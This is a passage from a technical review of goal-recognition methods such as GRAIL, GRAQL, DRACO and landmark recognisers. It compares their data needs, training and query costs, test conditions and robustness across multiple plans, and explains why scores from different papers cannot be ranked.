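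A recogniser can learn a great deal from one action here. Elhadad and colleagues list the actions as joint torques, but in Gallouédec and colleagues' version they are commands to move the gripper along three axes. If they are gripper commands, an efficient first action would point roughly at the target. If the arm also starts in the same position every time, GRAIL only has to compare this action with the typical first action for each target. Averaging the recorded first actions for each of the four targets might work as well as using four neural networks.

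This also casts doubt on Elhadad and colleagues' explanation for cloning's success, which is that cloned policies learn systematic deviations in the demonstrations. That fits the extra turns in MiniGrid, but the random errors in the arm's actions have no pattern to learn. Averaging over many demonstrations would cancel out most of these errors and leave something close to the efficient action. DRACO's policies were trained without these errors, but its distance measure samples an action from the policy, which adds its own randomness.

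### Little training, many recordings

In MiniGrid, Elhadad and colleagues trained each policy on seven trips and kept three for testing. The arm needed 150 recordings per goal for training, with another 50 for testing. The MiniGrid training times and overall storage were as follows:

| Recogniser | Needs an environment for training | Training per goal | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL with cloning | No | About 5 s | About 400 MB |
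| GRAIL with GAIL | Yes | About 60 s | About 800 MB |
| GRAIL with AIRL | Yes | About 240 s | About 800 MB |
| GRAQL | Yes | About 300 s | About 3,000 MB |

On the arm, all three versions of GRAIL trained in less than half the time DRACO took. Recognition took under a second on a laptop processor, because it only requires running each policy on the observed states.

These times exclude the work of producing the demonstrations. In MiniGrid the researchers wrote the trips themselves. For the arm, they first trained an agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm, and then recorded it. Producing the demonstrations required an environment, even though cloning did not. With a person, someone would have to record each trip and find out where the person was going. Each new goal needs its own recordings and its own policy, so the work grows in proportion to the number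 of goals.

Recording people also raises privacy concerns. Elhadad and colleagues recommend collecting and keeping as little sensitive behavioural data as possible, and letting people contest or override the goals a system infers.

### Training and testing on the same kind of agent

In every experiment, GRAIL's training and test trajectories came from the same source. The same preference produced all the biased trips, and the same SAC agent produced all the arm movements. GRAQL and DRACO saw no demonstrations, so they had to recognise the goals of an agent whose habits they could not learn. The experiments therefore compare methods that differ as much in the information they received as in their algorithms.

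A fairer test would give the same recordings to other methods that can use them. Ziebart and colleagues' method could learn the agent's costs from seven trips, and a process model or a small classifier could learn from the same data. Elhadad and colleagues tested none of these. They also left out a planner, which would have shown how much of GRAQL's difficulty came from ignoring habits and how much from poor training. They did use GRAQL's KL-based score, which was its strongest in Amado and colleagues' navigation tests.

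The researchers also tried several settings for each imitation algorithm and kept the best-performing ones. They don't describe a separate set of trajectories for this tuning, so GRAIL's scores may be slightly too high.

A recogniser that identifies a goal from one route may miss it from another. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tests this by generating five different plans for each goal and giving them to the landmark recogniser. With half the actions visible, average precision was 90% when the recogniser had to identify the goal from at least one of the five plans, but 54% when it had to do so from all five. With 10% visible, the figures were 57% and 13%. Some of the drop is inevitable because the second requirement is stricter. But the landmark recogniser doesn't learn from past routes, and one that imitates them, as GRAIL does, could be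 even more sensitive to a change of route. GRAIL's tests don't include agents who take unfamiliar routes, such as shoppers who avoid the park.

The agents were also all synthetic. Elhadad and colleagues use human habits to motivate GRAIL, but they wrote the park habit into the demonstrations. Real habits vary with the weather, the time of day and who the person is with, and seven trips might not cover that variation.

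### A different walker, start or map

A policy copied from one person can lead to wrong predictions about another. Suppose the park walker's neighbour, who has no interest in the park, sets out for the grocery. If the neighbour starts with two moves east, the calculation from the park walker's trips gives the workplace a probability of 0.87. A recogniser using only the map would leave the goals tied, which is a better answer for the neighbour. Systems that observe several people would need separate recordings for each person, or enough recordings to cover their different habits.

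A new starting point causes a different problem. GRAIL's definition allows demonstrations from many starting points, but Elhadad and colleagues set the starting position by hand in each environment. Someone who sets out from a friend's house may pass through cells that appear in no recording. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a cloned policy becomes less accurate in unfamiliar states. The fact that the observed agent chooses the states doesn't protect GRAIL here, because even the policy for the true goal wasn't trained on those cells.

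Changes to the layout can make a copied policy wrong even in states well covered by its training data. Fu and colleagues trained a learner in a small maze where it had to pass a wall on the left, then moved the opening to the right. The policy copied with GAIL kept heading for the blocked route. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The copied policy scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. A new policy trained on AIRL's learned reward scored 130.3, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

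AIRL succeeded in these tests only when its reward depended on the state alone. A reward that could also depend on the action mostly encouraged the learner to repeat the old behaviour. Elhadad and colleagues describe GRAIL's version of AIRL as learning a reward for each state and action. To benefit from Fu and colleagues' result, GRAIL would need a reward based only on states and would have to train a new policy for every goal each time the map changed.

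## Requirements, costs and test conditions side by side

GRAIL can learn a walker's habits from seven trips, but someone must record those trips first. Every recogniser has requirements of this kind, and published experiments measure only some of them. The table compares the nine cases, each represented by one system. A query is a single request to recognise a goal.

| Recogniser | Needs | Training | Work per query | Adding a goal | States and actions | Assumes that the agent |
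|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan costs | Domain model, initial state | None | Two planner runs per goal | Describe the goal | Discrete | Prefers cheaper plans |
| Landmarks | Domain model, initial state | None | Count achieved landmarks | Extract its landmarks | Discrete | Follows some valid plan |
| Inverse planning (SIPS) | Domain model, model of how the agent plans | None | Short searches as the record grows | Describe the goal | Discrete | Plans a little way ahead and makes mistakes |
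| GRAQL | Simulator | One table per goal | Look up each step | Train another table | Discrete | Wants to arrive soon |
| DRACO | Simulator, measure of distance to the goal | Two networks per goal | Run each policy on the observed states | Train two more networks | Discrete or continuous, including images | Acts most like the policy for its own goal |
| GRAML | Simulator | Practice policies and one comparison network | Compare the record with examples | Supply or generate an example | Discrete or continuous | Moves like the examples for its goal |
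| GRNet | 55,000 labelled plans per domain | One network per domain | Run the network once | Nothing, if the network knows its facts | Discrete | Acts like the agents in the training plans |
| Learned route costs | Map, road features, recorded trips | One set of costs | Add up routes to each destination | Nothing, if it is on the map | Discrete | Has the same preferences on every trip |
| GRAIL | Recordings for each goal (and a simulator, unless it uses cloning) | One policy per goal | Run each policy on the observed states | Record more trips and train another policy | Discrete or continuous | Acts like the recorded agents |

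The work needed to add a goal depends on how much the goals share, not on whether the recogniser uses planning, reinforcement learning or demonstrations. A recogniser with a separate learner for each goal needs more training, but one whose goals share a domain model, a set of road costs or a goal-conditioned policy only needs the new goal to be specified.

The landmark recogniser makes the weakest assumption about the agent, since any successful plan includes every landmark. However, it does not account for the cost of a detour.

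Most of these recognisers also assume that the agent never changes its mind. Few papers consider an environment that changes on its own; Masters and Vered found only two in their 2021 survey of model-based work. They also noticed that researchers tend to test a new approach under assumptions close to the simplest and relax these in later papers. The GRAIL experiments fit this pattern, with fixed starting positions, a known list of goals and an environment that never changes.

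### When training pays for itself

A planner-based recogniser repeats its planning for every query, while a trained one does most of its work once. Training saves time overall when

number of queries > training time / (planner time per query − policy time per query)

Nageris and colleagues measured all three times. DRACO trained for an average of 13.5 minutes and then saved 1.88 seconds per query compared with the planner, so it breaks even after about 430 queries. GRAQL trained for 1,108 minutes and saved 1.9 seconds per query, so it breaks even after about 35,000. A kitchen robot that recognised 20 recipes a day would recover DRACO's training time in about three weeks and GRAQL's in almost five years.

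These estimates are rough even for that one experiment. DRACO's training time had a standard deviation of 4.3 minutes, which gives a range of about 290 to 570 queries. Nageris and colleagues also don't say whether the training times are for one goal or a whole set. If they are for one goal, a problem with three candidates would need about 1,300 queries for DRACO and 105,000 for GRAQL. GRAQL must also load its tables before it can answer, which takes 3.4 minutes per table. Loading three tables cancels the time saved on about 320 queries.

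The speed of the alternative matters even more. Pereira and colleagues report maximum times of about 0.7 seconds for landmarks, 25 seconds for estimating plan costs without search, and 1,200 seconds for running a planner. The last figure is their 20-minute limit, so some problems would have taken longer. The table combines these times with the training times above.

| Time per query without training | Queries for DRACO to break even | Queries for GRAQL to break even |
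|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 1,400 | 111,000 |
| 2 s | 430 | 35,000 |
| 25 s | 33 | 2,700 |
| 1,200 s | 1 | 56 |

The last two rows are probably too favourable to training, because a domain that takes a planner 20 minutes is likely to take a reinforcement learner much longer to learn than a small grid. If a planner-based recogniser answers in less than 0.12 seconds, training DRACO never saves time.

Differences in hardware and tasks can also change the break-even point. The landmark recogniser took at most about 0.7 seconds in Pereira and colleagues' tests, but averaged 1.7 to 4.5 seconds when Gusmão and colleagues ran it on four of the same domains. With the slower times, DRACO would break even after 185 to 510 queries instead of 1,400.

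GRAQL's training time varies far more. Elhadad and colleagues trained it on a small grid in about 300 seconds per goal, using an ordinary processor. At that speed, GRAQL with three goals would take less total time than the two-second planner after about 470 queries. Nageris and colleagues' much longer average presumably includes the robot arm, which has far more states than a grid even after they divided its space into cells. Their planner ran only on the grids, so the figure of 35,000 may come from comparing training time on one kind of task with planning time on another.

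None of these calculations includes people's time. An expert who spends eight hours writing a domain model uses as much time as 35 of DRACO's training runs, or 14,400 queries to the two-second planner. Building a simulator could take far longer. Nageris and colleagues avoided most of this work because both simulators and a tool for generating PDDL files already existed. Amado and colleagues say that reinforcement learning saves the expert's time, but admit that it is hard to quantify how much.

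The same problem affects GRAIL. Cloning takes about 5 seconds per goal and recognition takes less than a second, so with three policies, GRAIL's total time would match that of the two-second planner within 15 queries. But even at one minute per trip, recording and labelling the 21 training trips would take 21 minutes, which is longer than DRACO's average training time.

Sometimes response time matters more than total time. A robot that must respond within half a second can't use a planner that takes two seconds, even for a single query. If a new goal appears and the robot needs an answer straight away, it can't wait 13 minutes for training. Language models avoid this training, but each query costs money. GPT-5.4 cost Gusmão and colleagues about two US cents per problem, and it still needed a domain model.

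### Where the test behaviour comes from

A recogniser has an advantage when the test behaviour resembles the behaviour it predicts. This affects the results for GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL differently.

Amado and colleagues compared GRAQL with a plan-cost method on plans from an optimal planner. These plans suit both methods, because both assume efficient behaviour. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair, but it does not show how well either method works for agents with habits.

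Amado and colleagues also took care not to favour GRAQL. They tried raising the values along one planned route in each table to give it a head start. They used one planner for these routes and another for the test plans, and chose problems with several optimal plans. The head start made no significant difference, so they left it out of the reported results. The noise they added helped the plan-cost method because it included only actions the agent could take. Most planner-based recognisers would treat a record with invalid actions as an impossible plan.

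Nageris and colleagues generated DRACO's test behaviour with A2C, another reinforcement learning algorithm. If both tend to choose the same route among equally short ones, that could explain some of DRACO's success on short records. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because DRACO was right ten times out of ten on the open grid with two goals, and guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same. Choosing the test routes at random from all the shortest ones would show how much any shared tendency contributed.

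GRAIL has the most direct advantage, because Elhadad and colleagues trained and tested it on behaviour from the same source. This is a fair test of whether GRAIL can learn from an agent it will later be used on, but it doesn't show whether GRAIL would do better than the other methods on an unfamiliar agent.

SIPS was less accurate than the plan-cost method in three of four domains, even on trajectories from its own model of the agent, which should have favoured it.

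Few of the nine cases have a good test on real behaviour. The strongest test is of learned route costs, which Ziebart and colleagues tried on new trips by working taxi drivers. But the training trips came from the same group of 25 drivers, so the result may not carry over to drivers with different preferences.

### Five plans for the same goal

Planner-generated tests are also limited because they usually include only one plan for each goal. Most planner-based recognisers are tested on problems that Ramírez and Geffner created or on a larger set derived from them. The larger set includes up to three random selections of actions from each plan, but the plan itself stays the same, even though an efficient agent could have chosen another.

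In February 2026, *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tested the landmark recogniser on different plans for the same goal. The researchers took Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 problems and used SymK, a planner that returns several of the best plans, to generate five plans per goal. They then removed actions at random from each plan and gave the recogniser the five partial plans separately.

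They summarise the results for each goal with a Version Coverage Score:

VCS = records recognised correctly / all records for that goal

A recogniser that identifies a goal from three of the goal's five plans scores 0.6. The researchers call it resilient for that goal if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With five plans, a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 requires at least three correct answers, and a threshold of 0.9 or 1 requires all five.

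The table gives the average positive predictive value, which is another name for precision:

| Actions visible | Threshold of 0 | At least 1 right | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 57% | 45% | 31% | 22% | 13% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% | 70% | 61% | 49% | 35% |
| 50% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 77% |
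| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

With half the actions visible, precision falls from 91% at the loosest threshold to 54% when all five answers must be right, while accuracy falls from 99% to 91%. With 10% visible, precision falls from 81% to 13% and accuracy from 95% to 76%. Accuracy falls much less because it also counts correctly rejected goals. The recogniser returned an average of 1.13 goals with half the actions visible and 1.47 with 10%.

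The threshold of 0 is puzzling. No score can be lower than 0, so every goal should pass, but precision in that column is well below 100%. The paper doesn't explain how precision depends on the threshold. The requirement of at least one right answer is easier to interpret, so it is a better starting point for measuring the drop.

The researchers conclude that the landmark recogniser has a planner bias. They note that it didn't deteriorate on the older dataset as it did on the new one, and that its accuracy on the older dataset was 85% with 10% of the actions visible and 95% with half visible. But the older figures are averages over single records, while the strict thresholds require several successes for the same goal, so it would be fairer to compare them with the average accuracy over the five plans.

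We can estimate this average if the thresholds count right answers. A goal that the recogniser identifies from three of its five plans then passes three of the five thresholds, which run from "at least 1" to "all 5". The average accuracy over the five thresholds therefore equals the average accuracy per plan, which is about 82% with 10% of the actions visible and 96% with half visible. Both are close to the results on the older dataset. On this reading, the new plans are about as easy as the old ones on average, and the strict thresholds show that the recogniser is inconsistent across plans for the same goal.

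It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from the plans, because the five records for a goal differ both in their plans and in which actions the researchers happened to remove. A short record might lead to the wrong answer only because the most informative action is missing. When the whole plan is visible, only the plan differs, and precision barely changes. This is partly because every plan includes the landmarks, so the choice of plan could still matter in shorter records. Removing five random sets of actions from the same plan would have shown how much the results vary when the plan stays the same, but the study didn't include this test.

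The list of candidate goals can cause errors too. In the paper's main example, the candidates are towers of blocks that spell RAW, DRAW, ROW and EAR. With half the actions visible, the recogniser identified DRAW from only one of its five plans. An agent building DRAW will normally build RAW first and then put D on top. Landmark scores are unreliable when one goal is part of another, so some of these errors might occur with any plan.

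*Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) provides more evidence that the structure of the goals matters. It introduces three datasets in which the candidate goals contain different numbers of facts, and reports that this affects the landmark recogniser's performance. It also reports that the recogniser does better when it ignores landmarks that are already true at the start. In the earlier block example, RED ranked ahead of BED because the recogniser counted such landmarks.

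Five plans may not represent much variety, either, because SymK looks for the best plans, which could be nearly identical. For example, five of the twenty shortest routes to the grocery could all start east and avoid the park. The researchers suggest using a planner that looks for diverse plans. They also tested only the landmark recogniser, so their results don't show whether plan-cost, reinforcement learning or imitation methods are more resilient.

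The Version Coverage Score is still a useful addition to the usual averages. A kitchen robot that recognises half of all recipes every time has the same average success rate as one that recognises every recipe half the time. If a recipe counts only when all five of its plans lead to the right answer, the first robot scores 50%, while the second would score about 3% if its errors were independent.

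### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

It is tempting to collect the best score from each paper and sort the recognisers by it. The landmark recogniser shows why this doesn't work. These are some of its published scores with 10% of the actions visible:

| Source | Problems | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiari and colleagues | Six domains | Right answers, with partial credit for ties | 28.0% |
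| Pereira and colleagues | Blocks World, no threshold | True goal among those returned | 39.9% |
| Gusmão and colleagues | Four domains | True goal among those returned | 44.8% |
| *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* | Older dataset | Correct decisions to accept or reject each candidate | 85% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Blocks World, 20% threshold | True goal among those returned | 86.4% |

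Slightly different versions of what is essentially one landmark method scored between 28% and 86%. A new recogniser that scored 60% could look much better or much worse than landmarks, depending on which row it was compared with.

The number of candidate goals affects how hard a problem is. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and 5% of the time with twenty. Elhadad and colleagues used two to six candidates, while Blocks World has about twenty. In Elhadad and colleagues' tests with efficient agents and 10% of each trip visible, GRAQL had an F1-score of 0.80 with two goals and 0.51 with six. The score with six goals is lower, but it is three times what guessing would achieve, compared with 1.6 times for two goals.

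Percentages of visible behaviour are not comparable either. In Gusmão and colleagues' tests, 10% meant one action on average in the campus domain and 5.7 in the dock-worker domain. The position of the visible steps also matters. GRAIL received the start of each trajectory, whereas GRAQL and DRACO, in their original tests, received steps from anywhere in it, which could include a revealing step near the end.

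The meaning of "noise" also differs between tests. Some add wasteful actions that the agent really takes, some add a random error to every action, and some insert observations of things that never happened. A recogniser that does well on one of these tests may fail another.

Even recognisers in the same experiment may receive different information, as DRACO, GRAQL and the planner did in Nageris and colleagues' grid tests. Such tests are a reasonable way to compare whole systems, but they can't show which algorithm would make better use of the same evidence.

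Results for older methods also depend on who runs them. Pereira and colleagues had to write their own version of Sohrabi and colleagues' 2016 recogniser because the original code was unavailable. They set it to find 1,000 plans per problem, and it ran out of time in every domain except campus. They had the original code for a 2015 recogniser by E-Martín and colleagues, but it performed worse than its published results and gave every candidate the same score in some domains. They suspected that differences between the datasets were responsible, but had not resolved the matter when they wrote the paper. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well either recogniser would perform if its original developers ran it.
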